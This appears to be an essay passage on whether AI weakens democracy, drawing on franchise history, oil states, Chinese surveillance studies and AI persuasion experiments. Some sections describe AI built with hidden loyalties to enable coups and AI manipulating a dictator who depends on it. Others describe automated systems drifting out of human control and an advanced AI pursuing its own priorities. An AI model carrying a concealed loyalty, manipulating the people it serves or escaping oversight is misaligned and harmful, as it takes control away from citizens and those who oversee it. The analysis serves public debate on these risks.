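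This explains why people got schooling better than it explains why they got the vote. A factory owner gains from workers who can read, but not from workers who can vote to tax him. South Korea and Taiwan educated their populations under authoritarian governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI might erode human influence, argues that this investment in education helped bring about democracy, but only after two generations.

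### Why the rich gave up their monopoly on voting

In the nineteenth century, the wealthy men who controlled Europe's parliaments gave the vote to poorer men who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain this as a way to avoid revolution. An elite facing an angry crowd could offer money instead, but the crowd had good reason to doubt the payments would continue after it went home. The vote made the offer believable, because poorer people could then set taxes themselves.

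Their model compares the two offers. Suppose a poor person earns y a year, and would receive an extra T if the government taxed the rich as heavily as it practically could. In any given year there is a probability q that the poor can threaten a revolution, and without democracy the elite pays only in those years. To someone who could revolt now, the elite's promise is worth the same as a steady yearly income of

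y + T × [1 − β(1 − q)]

where β, a number between 0 and 1, is the value a person puts on next year's income relative to this year's. The vote is worth y + T, because the payments arrive every year.

Suppose y is 10, T is 5 and β is 0.9, and a revolution would leave each poor person with 13 a year after the destruction. If poor people can threaten revolt only one year in ten, the elite's promise is worth 10.95 a year, which is less than they would get from a revolution, so they will revolt unless they get the vote, which is worth 15. If they can threaten revolt eight years in ten, the promise is worth 14.1, and the elite can prevent a revolt with money alone.

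In this model, people who are always ready to revolt are less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe. Its government created a welfare state while a Prussian oligarchy kept most of the real power. This is a precedent for Harari's vision of people who are comfortable but powerless, although German workers were still needed in the factories.

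Britain fits the theory well. After years of riots, the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced electoral reform in 1831, telling parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Under the resulting act, only 813,000 people could vote and about 23 million still could not. The next extension came in 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency.

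Evidence from other countries also supports the theory, though less clearly. The revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany led to reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) tested the theory on Europe between 1820 and 1938 and found support for it. But Democratic Audit also notes large demonstrations that produced no obvious reform. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves accept that changing values and competition between politicians played a part, especially in winning women the vote.

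If they are right, Harari is wrong about where people's power came from. Governments made concessions because people could revolt, and people without jobs can revolt too. The downturn before the 1867 reform probably made many workers less useful to their employers, yet it increased the pressure on parliament. Mass unemployment caused by AI might also increase the pressure on governments.

AI would weaken people's position much more if it made revolt hopeless. In the example, suppose automated policing meant that people could expect only 9 from a revolution instead of 13. They already earn 10, so the elite would have no reason to offer them anything.

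But people in democracies already have the vote, and the model assumes that nobody can take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by saying that people are hard to exclude once they have voting rights and political parties. *A Theory of Political Transitions*, a separate working paper by Acemoglu and Robinson, drops the assumption and allows the elite to mount a coup. The elite are most tempted to do so in very unequal countries, where democracy costs the rich most in taxes. This suggests a better argument for Harari's conclusion than the one he gives: AI could endanger democracy by widening inequality, which raises the reward for a coup, and by making resistance easier to suppress, which lowers the risk.

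### Soldiers and pensioners

Rich countries stopped needing mass armies decades ago, which provides a partial test of Harari's argument. In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the political scientists Scheve and Stasavage collected tax rates for twenty countries over two centuries. They found that mass warfare led governments to tax the rich heavily, while democracy and high inequality were not enough to do so. Governments conscripted men but not capital, and the owners of capital often profited from wartime demand. Heavy taxes on the rich seemed a fair way to make up for this, and even right-wing parties had to make concessions.

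Top tax rates fell steeply in the later twentieth century. Scheve and Stasavage doubt that the conditions for the earlier high rates will return, since drones and precision weapons have made mass armies unnecessary. Harari seems to be right on this point, because ordinary people lost one of their best arguments for taxing the rich when states needed fewer soldiers.

They lost little else. Average government revenue in the twenty countries rose from 9% of GDP in 1900 to 20% in 1950, and then to 43% by the end of the century, while top tax rates were falling. Men kept the vote after the army no longer needed them. But the state still needed them as workers and taxpayers, so this evidence only shows what happens when people lose their military usefulness.

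Under the theory, taxes on the rich could also return without a war, because voters support such taxes when they believe the state has favoured the wealthy. If governments gave AI companies subsidies or special legal protection, people might demand compensation even if their work was no longer needed.

Pensioners are a harder case for Harari. Most neither work nor fight, yet governments treat them well. In 2010 Britain's coalition government promised to raise the state pension every year by earnings growth, inflation or 2.5%, whichever was highest. From 2016, the next government froze most working-age benefits for four years but kept raising pensions. If usefulness determined how governments treat people, the government should have done the reverse. A much better explanation is that pensioners vote in large numbers.

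But pensioners have allies whom Harari's useless class might lack. Workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and many people feel that pensioners have earned their money by paying in for decades. Someone who never found a first job could not make that claim. Pensions also come largely from taxes on workers, so the state still depends on its population.

### Governments that live on oil

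Oil states come closer to the situation Harari fears. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on income from a natural resource, paid mostly by foreigners, rather than on taxes from its own people. If people have influence because their government needs their taxes, they should have less influence in these countries. The idea that natural wealth can harm a country's politics or economy is called the resource curse.

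Ross's review *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. No country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960. The money allows a ruler to keep taxes low and reward supporters. The review found much less agreement about whether oil harms existing democracies, partly because so few of them are oil-rich.

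Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, thought that oil might not be what makes oil states authoritarian. An older cause, such as colonial history, might have kept these states authoritarian even without oil. They used data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past, which removes the effect of any characteristics of the country that don't change. They found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy.

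Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the relationship between oil and democratisation changed after 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as the oil producers. Andersen and Ross attributed the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few large foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms.

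This reply is convincing, because a theory about governments that live on oil money can't apply to a period when most of them received hardly any. It also reveals a problem with the obvious answer to inequality from AI. A government that taxes AI companies' profits heavily and shares them out starts to resemble an oil state, whereas one that lets the companies keep their profits still has to tax everybody else.

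Oil does not seem to weaken strong democracies. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries with blends of similar countries that had no oil boom. In most cases oil reduced democracy in the long run, but not where democracy had been strong beforehand. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that even in Guyana, a fragile democracy that recently became rich in oil, politics has not changed in the way the resource curse would suggest.

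Norway is the usual example of success. It became a stable democracy in 1905, and had honest officials and an active press long before anyone found oil there. It saved the oil proceeds in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But only about 30% of the state's revenue comes from oil, and Norwegians still do the country's work and pay most of the remaining revenue. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can control a great deal of unearned money, but we can't learn from it what would happen if the state hardly needed its citizens.

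### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the oil comparison to AI in their 2025 essay series The Intelligence Curse. They argue that governments and companies look after people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. If AI does all the work, the first reason disappears, and powerful organisations "will lose their incentives to invest in people".

Drago and Laine think this curse would be stronger than the one that comes with oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could staff the ministries and would not run out. Parents may still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine argue that a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has little reason to pay for schools.

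Drago and Laine's view of people's material prospects is bleaker than Harari's, in which people without work could still live comfortably. They reply, in effect, that having enough money to support these people doesn't give a country a reason to do so. They expect that any country that taxed AI to pay its citizens an income would risk falling behind countries that invested the money instead.

That risk is real but easy to exaggerate. The governments that Scheve and Stasavage studied were collecting 43% of GDP by the end of the twentieth century, and competition from countries with lower taxes did not force them to stop. Some of that spending paid for itself by making workers more productive, which it would no longer do if workers were not needed. But governments also kept paying pensions, which never had that justification.

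The argument is most persuasive about dictatorships, but even there fear of revolt matters. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were each ruled by one autocrat from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they fear losing power.

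Drago and Laine don't expect that fear to protect people from a government with advanced AI, because such a government could spot most threats early and defeat an uprising with drones. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. People in a democracy can still remove a government that neglects them, unless something has already made their votes ineffective. Whether that would happen is the hardest question left open.

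The oil comparison also assumes that somebody owns and controls the AI. In the online discussion *I've held this view for years and am even more pessimistic*, a reader objected that advanced AI might be a powerful actor with its own priorities. The reply was that AI creates incentives similar to oil's, whether or not it behaves like a resource.

### Power that nobody takes

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without anyone trying to take it from them. Societies serve human needs partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because societies cannot function without human labour and cooperation. The researchers think this dependence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

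A state depends on its people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and interpret the law as officials and judges. Suppose a tax office lets AI decide disputed cases because it is faster and takes no bribes. Citizens may get better service, but they can no longer appeal to an official's sense of fairness, and the office needs fewer people who might object to a cruel policy. If courts and police forces do the same, elections can continue while ministers rely on AI to draft, apply and interpret the laws.

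Competition makes it hard to stop AI from replacing people. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind a rival. Companies that profit from automation can also spend those profits on lobbying against limits on it.

In this account, owners and politicians could lose control too, so it may link Harari's two versions of the danger. An elite might hand decisions to AI systems because each handover is profitable, and end up unable to follow or reverse what they do. This could happen without the systems turning on the elite the way Vortigern's mercenaries turned on him.

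Kulveit and colleagues are also more pessimistic than Harari about redistribution. If most people lived on payments from the state, they would depend on the government for food and housing, and it would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues write that the state "would now have gained economic leverage over humans." A payment that a minister can cancel gives people much less security than an asset they own, although a government can seize assets too.

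*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. An obvious objection is that a slow loss gives people time to notice and respond. The tax office, for example, could bring back human appeals after the first scandal. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the institutions people would use to respond would be weakening at the same time. This is possible, but it would require failures in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another faster than people can correct any of them. Their paper shows how this might happen but not how likely it is.

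### Orders that nobody can refuse

A coup would produce the same result much faster. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power illegally needs help from many people. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to carry out unlawful orders, and technicians have to keep communications running. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building, but the troops refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

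The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that one of them will stop it. Suppose a plot needs 100 people to cooperate, and each has a 3% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody stops it is 0.97 to the 100th power, or about 5%. If machines do most of the work and only five people have to cooperate, that chance rises to about 86%. Real people don't decide independently, since one refusal encourages others and fear can silence a whole regiment, but each person a machine replaces is still one fewer who might refuse.

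Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could insist on military AI that obeys one person instead of the law. Someone who helps build an AI system could give it a hidden loyalty, which it would keep after other people came to rely on it. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

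These dangers don't require mass unemployment. A country could have plenty of jobs for nurses and builders and still lose its democracy if it automated the army and a few key offices. Harari's 2018 warning about perfectly obedient AI applies more directly to this risk than to the job market. A machine that refused unlawful orders would restore some of the protection that soldiers now provide, but somebody would have to decide which orders it should refuse and make sure nobody secretly changed those rules.

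### Acting while people still have leverage

Institutions often outlast the conditions that created them. Men kept the vote after mass armies disappeared, and Norway's democracy survived the arrival of oil. One reason is that political parties organise around existing voters and lose elections if they ignore them. Judges and officials also have careers and habits that depend on the rules staying in place. These protections can work even when employers don't need the voters' labour, but they require people in important positions to keep following the rules when a ruler tells them not to. Automating those positions could therefore do more damage than automating ordinary jobs.

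Voters can also act before they lose their leverage. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, poor citizens distrust a promise of money because the elite can stop paying once the threat of revolt passes, but they accept the vote because it changes who makes later decisions. This suggests that a promise of generous benefits would be worth less to today's workers than ownership of assets or legal limits on who controls automated forces. They would have to get that ownership or those limits while strikes still cause economic damage and soldiers can still refuse orders.

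AI could also help people organise. A tenants' group that can't afford a lawyer could use it to read a planning law, draft an objection and find others with the same complaint. That might let small groups do what only parties and trade unions could do before. But organising works best when people have something to withhold. Striking workers can stop a factory, while unemployed people, however well organised, still depend on votes, courts or protest. Governments can also use AI, including to monitor the people organising.

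### How to tell who is right

The United States still needs its people. American workers receive a record low share of income, but it is still around half, and most federal revenue comes from taxes on individuals' incomes and pay. The survival of American elections is therefore weak evidence that people would keep political power if they were no longer needed.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. A large rise in the share that comes from AI companies would show that governments were coming to depend less on workers. Workers might still have political power, though, because they might have voted to use that money for their own benefits.

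Harari's view would gain support if established democracies began to neglect people whose work had lost its value, even though those people still voted as often as everyone else. If benefits instead followed turnout, as they seem to with British pensioners, his critics would have the better case. Cuts to schools would be ambiguous evidence, because children can't vote and a government might reasonably spend less on job training if there were fewer jobs. The collapse of a weak democracy would not be strong evidence for either side, since both expect weak democracies to be in danger.

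Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking whether power is passing to AI itself by measuring how many major corporate decisions it makes and how much money it spends without supervision. The most useful measure of coup risk would be the number of people who must agree before an automated police or military system acts. A government that cut that number from hundreds to a handful would have removed an important check on its power, even if every citizen still had a job and a vote.

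## Does AI give dictatorships an advantage over democracies?

Harari sees democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. In a dictatorship, information flows to one centre, where the ruler makes the decisions. Companies, associations and individuals make most decisions in a democracy, without asking the central government. He told Gardels that democracies also have ways to correct the government's mistakes, including elections, courts and a free press.

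In his Atlantic essay, Harari argues that the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one because nobody in Moscow could process all the available information fast enough to make good decisions. AI might remove that handicap, because machine learning improves with amounts of information that would overwhelm people. He imagines a dictatorship that makes DNA sequencing compulsory and collects everyone's medical records in one place. Its researchers would have an immense advantage over those in countries that keep such records private.

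The argument combines the claim that AI might help dictators stay in power with the claim that it might help dictatorships make better decisions than democracies do. These claims need different evidence, because a government can be very good at catching dissidents and still run its economy badly, as North Korea's did long before modern AI.

### Hayek and the planner's computer

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case against central planning in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is always scattered among many people, who each know a little about their own circumstances, such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to leave half empty. Prices let them act on one another's knowledge without having to share it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people all over the world use less of it, though hardly any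 of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

More computing power solves part of this problem. A planner with the right figures can now do calculations that were impossible in 1945, and phones, sensors and payment systems transmit much local knowledge as it arises. A central computer could easily detect the idle machine. It is harder to collect knowledge that people have never put into words, such as a mechanic's sense that an engine sounds wrong, although AI can learn some of these skills from recordings.

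But markets also create new information. A family may not know what a larger flat is worth to it until it has to give up something else to pay the rent. If a planner asked, the family could exaggerate without giving anything up, just as a factory manager has reason to request more steel than he needs. A planner with a faster computer still can't collect this information if nobody has had to make the choices that produce it.

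But Hayek was arguing against central planning, and a dictator doesn't have to plan the economy. China's rulers leave most prices to the market, so they get much of this information without holding competitive elections. Political opinion has no equivalent of a price. A ruler who wants to know what people think of the government has to ask them or listen in, and frightened people are careful about what they say.

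### What frightened people don't say

The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make this problem worse. Officials in a dictatorship falsify figures that affect their careers, and an algorithm trained on those figures will reproduce the falsehoods. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but journalists and opposition parties can complain about them in public. Farrell (2023) says in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that he co-wrote the essay out of annoyance with Harari's.

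Farrell concedes that his essay offered plausible claims rather than proof. Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in San Diego, supplied some evidence. Yang ran 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo through software that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. The software was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. People had learned to avoid dangerous language, so the training data contained few examples of it. According to Yang's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people say what they think and the censors most need to catch it.

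Adding more censored data barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which Beijing did not censor, helped a lot. One of Farrell's readers compared this to an old joke in which the Soviets conquer the world but keep Finland capitalist to find out what things should cost.

Censors can now apply Yang's remedy much more easily, since current language models are trained on text from all over the world, including plenty of uncensored argument. That should help a government recognise written dissent, but it won't reveal opinions people keep to themselves. Another of Farrell's readers objected that the Communist Party has ruled China since 1949 with informants and reports from local officials, so it may not need especially good data to survive. This is a fair point about survival, but it gives little support to the claim that dictatorships will make better decisions.

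Bad information can also come from a ruler's own advisers. *Why did Putin invade Ukraine*, a theoretical paper from the University of Chicago, describes a vicious circle. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but makes losing power more dangerous, so the dictator appoints loyal people over competent ones and gets worse advice. An AI adviser might help break the circle because it has no career to protect, but the officials who choose its data could still skew it to protect their own.

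China's pandemic health codes show how officials can corrupt an automated system. A red code marked someone as an infection risk and could stop them from travelling. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the codes would have mistaken public anger for an outbreak of disease.

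### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI helps a dictatorship control people. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with about 3 million government purchasing contracts and records of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. Police forces bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after local unrest. When unrest increased by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), this led purchases to rise by about 0.2 standard deviations.

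It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the cameras caused the protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people come out to protest but which the police can't control. They compared how much unrest rose in favourable weather in places with more police AI and places with less. One standard deviation more AI reduced the weather's effect by a quarter. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half.

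Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that the result does not just reflect some places being richer or better run. But the estimates are fairly imprecise, and police AI was not distributed at random. Beraja and colleagues say that AI is not the main reason for China's political stability.

Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer people the following year, and a larger share of new recruits had desk jobs. This is a small step towards a police force with fewer officers who might refuse an order.

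The purchases also helped the companies. In the two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for shops and other commercial customers, and the firm became three times as likely to start exporting. Inventors' fear that the state will take what they build seems to matter less when the state badly wants the product. That fear is why dictatorships are supposed to discourage innovation.

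Yet protest in China has continued to increase. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in the incidents recorded by the China Dissent Monitor. Many are about unpaid wages, seized land or pollution, and censoring online complaints doesn't resolve these grievances. The rise is compatible with the results on facial recognition, because protest might have increased faster without the technology. But it suggests that surveillance has not come close to the total control Harari describes.

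In Iran, a grimmer example, the government installed AI cameras to identify women who broke the dress code, but Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the cameras did not stop the defiance or the huge uprising of January 2026. The regime survived by shooting people, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. In a later essay, *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) points out that "seeing is not enforcing". People still have to make the arrests, at least until machines can.

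### Why a watchlist fills up with innocent people

It is much easier to identify a known person than to predict who will become a threat. Suppose software scans a million people, of whom 100 are planning to resist the government, and is right about 99% of people in both groups. It flags 99 of the 100 plotters, along with 1% of everybody else, or 9,999 people. The share of suspects who are real threats is

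99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Anastasopoulos and Lian use this sort of arithmetic to argue that AI can't provide a perfect police state. If the government raises the threshold for suspicion, it misses real opponents, but lowering it means punishing people who have done nothing, who then learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe.

They go too far in saying that no amount of processing power can change this. If the software were right about 99.99% of people, it would flag about 100 plotters and 100 innocent people, so half its suspects would be real. AI agents could also read the messages of everyone on the list, a job that once required many analysts. And a ruler might not mind a few thousand wrongful arrests. Their stronger point is that people adapt. Once the police look for certain words, dissidents stop using them, so the software's accuracy last year is a poor guide to its accuracy this year.

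### Can a government "hack" people?

Harari thinks that AI will eventually see through such precautions. At Davos in 2020, Harari proposed what he thought might be "the defining equation of life in the twenty-first century":

B × C × D = AHH

In Harari's equation, B × C × D = AHH, B stands for biological knowledge, C for computing power, D for data and AHH for the ability to hack humans. By hacking people, he means understanding their fears, desires and political views better than they do, and using this to predict and manipulate their decisions. The equation is a slogan, since nobody can measure its terms. But because the terms are multiplied, it rightly implies that data are useless to a government that doesn't know how to interpret them.

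Harari's main example is a bracelet that every North Korean would have to wear. It would measure blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity, and a man who clapped for the leader while feeling angry would be sent to a prison camp. No government has shown that it can identify people's feelings this way. A man's heart could race because he hates the leader, has toothache or is terrified of the bracelet. With 25 million people wearing one, false alarms would again be a problem.

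Manipulation is easier to test. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to chat with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Each model had instructions to argue for a position, and people rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after. The average conversation moved them by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers followed up on one model and found that between 36% and 42% of its effect remained a month later.

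Harari's equation implies that an AI that knows more about a person should be much more persuasive. In the experiment, personal information such as age, political party and the reasons for an opinion added only 0.43 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, and training a model with ten times as much compute added about 1.6. The experiment gave no sign that far more intimate data would work better, but it can't rule this out because it didn't include brain scans or years of private messages.

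AI has nevertheless proved more persuasive than elite debaters in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters who returned had eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, but were still 4.1 points behind.

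The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a person. Human debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write them, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Its advantage seems to have come from its knowledge and speed rather than from anything like hacking. In a separate test, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

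*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults in which a short chat with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The chats changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who did. A government could therefore find AI more useful for mobilising its supporters than for persuading its opponents.

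### Persuasion with and without a rival

In all these experiments, people were paid to take part and heard from an AI that argued for one side. In a democracy, people could close the window or ask a rival party's AI for the opposite case. Hackenburg and colleagues also found in 2025 that extra training could make a small open-weight model, the kind that runs on a laptop, about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a small party could afford a persuasive AI. If several sides have one, some of the effects should cancel out, although the side that reaches more people would still have an advantage.

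A dictatorship can block rival chatbots and make pupils or soldiers talk to the official one. In this respect, the experiments resemble a classroom in a dictatorship more than an election campaign. But the ruler would have trouble finding out whether the lessons had worked, because the pupils would have good reason to say they had.

Harari also worries about bots that pretend to be human. In 2023, he said that if people can't tell who is real, trust will collapse, and that dictatorships might cope but democracies would not (Vanham and Gordon, 2023, *'Sapiens' author Yuval Noah Harari warns that A.I. could erode trust*). This is plausible, since citizens who can't have an honest argument will find it hard to govern themselves. But dictatorships need trust too. Carrozza and colleagues argue that people who keep running into automated censorship may lose confidence in the government behind it,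 which could encourage the protests the censorship was meant to prevent.

The evidence on persuasion also supports Harari's warning to dictators that AI could capture them. He told Gardels that whoever controls the person at the top controls the empire, and that dictators tend to be paranoid and easy to manipulate. To change a democracy's policy, an AI might have to persuade a majority of parliament, and the courts or the voters could still reverse the change. In a dictatorship it would have to persuade only one person, who may already rely on it for most of what he knows. The programmer who trained the AI could use it in the same way, so the danger exists even if the AI has no aims of its own.

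### The American lead and the countries in between

American companies lead in AI, which counts against Harari's 2018 argument about data. If access to everybody's data were decisive, China should be ahead. Farrell and colleagues describe how common this expectation was, and quote the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, who compared data to oil and China to OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. The American lead is weaker evidence that democracy itself is better for AI, because China's companies also have far fewer advanced chips, and its facial-recognition companies did well because of repression.

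Democracies also use and sell surveillance technology. The database of AI surveillance deals that Beraja and colleagues used to track exports covers 75 countries, and includes a German company that sold security systems to China and an Israeli one that supplied Brazil's federal police. In 2018 Harari called the occupied West Bank a prototype of total surveillance, which lets surprisingly few Israeli soldiers control about 2.5 million Palestinians. Israel is a democracy for its citizens, but those Palestinians can't vote in its elections, and surveillance is most dangerous when the people under it can't remove whoever is watching.

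Courts can also make a difference if the government obeys them. In 2019 the Moscow metro's facial-recognition system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he staged a one-man protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that he won his case in 2023 at the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled that mass facial recognition without strict safeguards violates privacy. By then Russia had stopped recognising the court, so the ruling matters more in the European democracies that still do.

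AI may make the greatest difference in the many countries that are neither secure democracies nor established dictatorships. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts 88 democracies and 91 autocracies, the first time in twenty years that autocracies have been in the majority, though the count doesn't show whether AI contributed. China spent decades building up neighbourhood committees, local police stations and informants before it added AI. Carrozza and colleagues point out that a government without such a network can now buy much of the surveillance equipment as a package, and that Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia have shown interest. The buyers may only want to catch thieves, but cameras are difficult to remove once they are connected to a national identity database, and the next government will inherit them.

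## Will AI widen the gap between rich and poor countries?

The few countries that industrialised first in the nineteenth century went on to conquer or exploit much of the world, and Harari thinks AI could have the same result. At Davos in 2020, he said that unless countries shared the benefits, AI would probably make a few high-tech hubs immensely rich while the rest would "either go bankrupt or become exploited data-colonies". A data colony, in his sense, is a country that supplies data to foreign AI powers and depends on their systems.

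Harari thinks AI could widen the gap through trade, data or war. Factories might move back to rich countries once machines in California can make clothes or cars more cheaply than workers in Mexico. Someone in San Francisco or Beijing might know enough secrets about a country's politicians, judges and journalists to control them. Countries with AI weapons might easily defeat countries without them.

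### India, Japan and the railways

In his interview with The Week, Harari told Indian readers that ignoring AI would be like ignoring trains in the nineteenth century. He said the British conquered India because they had this technology and India didn't. But the East India Company won control of Bengal after the Battle of Plassey in 1757, almost 70 years before the first public steam railway opened in England. By the time India's first passenger line opened in 1853, Britain already dominated most of the subcontinent. Industrial technology helped Britain hold and exploit India more than it helped Britain conquer it.

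By 1900 India had one of the largest railway networks in the world, but the colonial government decided what the network was for, and most Indians stayed poor. Japan opened its first railway in 1872 with British engineers and money borrowed in London. Its government stayed independent, trained its own engineers and built an industrial economy within a few decades. Harari lists Japan among the conquerors, but it began by buying other countries' inventions.

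The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds the same pattern more generally. The countries that gained most from steam power, electricity and computers built the necessary infrastructure, skills and institutions and quickly found uses for the technology, even though they had not always invented it.

AI has also spread much faster than earlier technologies. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Anyone with a phone and a connection can use a chatbot on the day it comes out, whereas steam engines had to be shipped overseas. This gives the leading countries less time to exploit a monopoly on AI software, though chips and data centres are as hard to move and copy as steam engines were.

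Harari told The Week that autonomous drones, ships and tanks will make all existing armies obsolete. If so, a country that leads in AI could threaten others much as Britain did with its gunboats. But a military advantage leads to conquest only if the stronger country wants to conquer and expects to get away with it. In the 2020 speech, Harari said that most countries no longer dream of annexing their neighbours, and he warned leaders that they were neglecting the international order that made this possible. New weapons also don't always favour the richer side. Cheap drones have helped Ukraine hold off a much larger army, although Ukraine has also relied heavily on foreign equipment and money.

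### Shirts and phone calls

Many poor countries have grown by exporting goods that take a lot of cheap labour to make. Harari's main example is the clothing industry, which employs millions of people in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh.

Suppose a shirt for the American market costs $2 to sew by hand in a low-wage country and 50 cents to ship. An American factory whose robots sew a shirt for $4 can't compete on price. If the robots' cost falls to $1.50 per shirt, the American factory can undercut the $2.50 import. The foreign factory could buy the same robots, but its shirts would cost $2 with shipping, and its low wages would no longer give it an advantage. Even if cheap land or electricity kept the factory where it was, robots would do the sewing instead of workers.

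The best-known attempt to bring such work back to rich countries failed. Adidas opened two highly automated shoe factories, one in Germany and one near Atlanta, but announced in 2019 that it would close both and use the technology at its suppliers in Asia. Those factories predate today's AI, so their failure doesn't rule out success with better robots. But AI has improved most at office work, and the World Bank lists its possible spread to manual tasks among the main uncertainties about its effects.

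Poor countries are less exposed to AI automation for now because of the kinds of jobs their people do. Harari told The Week that AI could replace an investment banker, who works only with information, more easily than a nurse, who has to comfort a child while giving an injection. Poor countries have relatively few bankers. According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries.

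Call centres and back offices are the obvious exception. The World Bank reports growing pressure on countries that do this work for foreign companies. In South Asia, generative AI is already changing jobs, especially at firms with close links to the world economy. The danger Harari illustrated with textiles has reached call-centre and back-office workers first.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. The World Bank finds that ChatGPT has displaced workers much more in high-income countries than elsewhere, and that employment in developing countries has risen in the sectors most exposed to AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that South Asia's exposed sectors are also attracting more international partnerships. This may be because AI lets Indian firms take on more complicated work for foreign clients. But total employment in a sector can grow while its call-centre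 workers lose their jobs, and a country that loses those jobs loses one of the few ways to earn export income without building factories.

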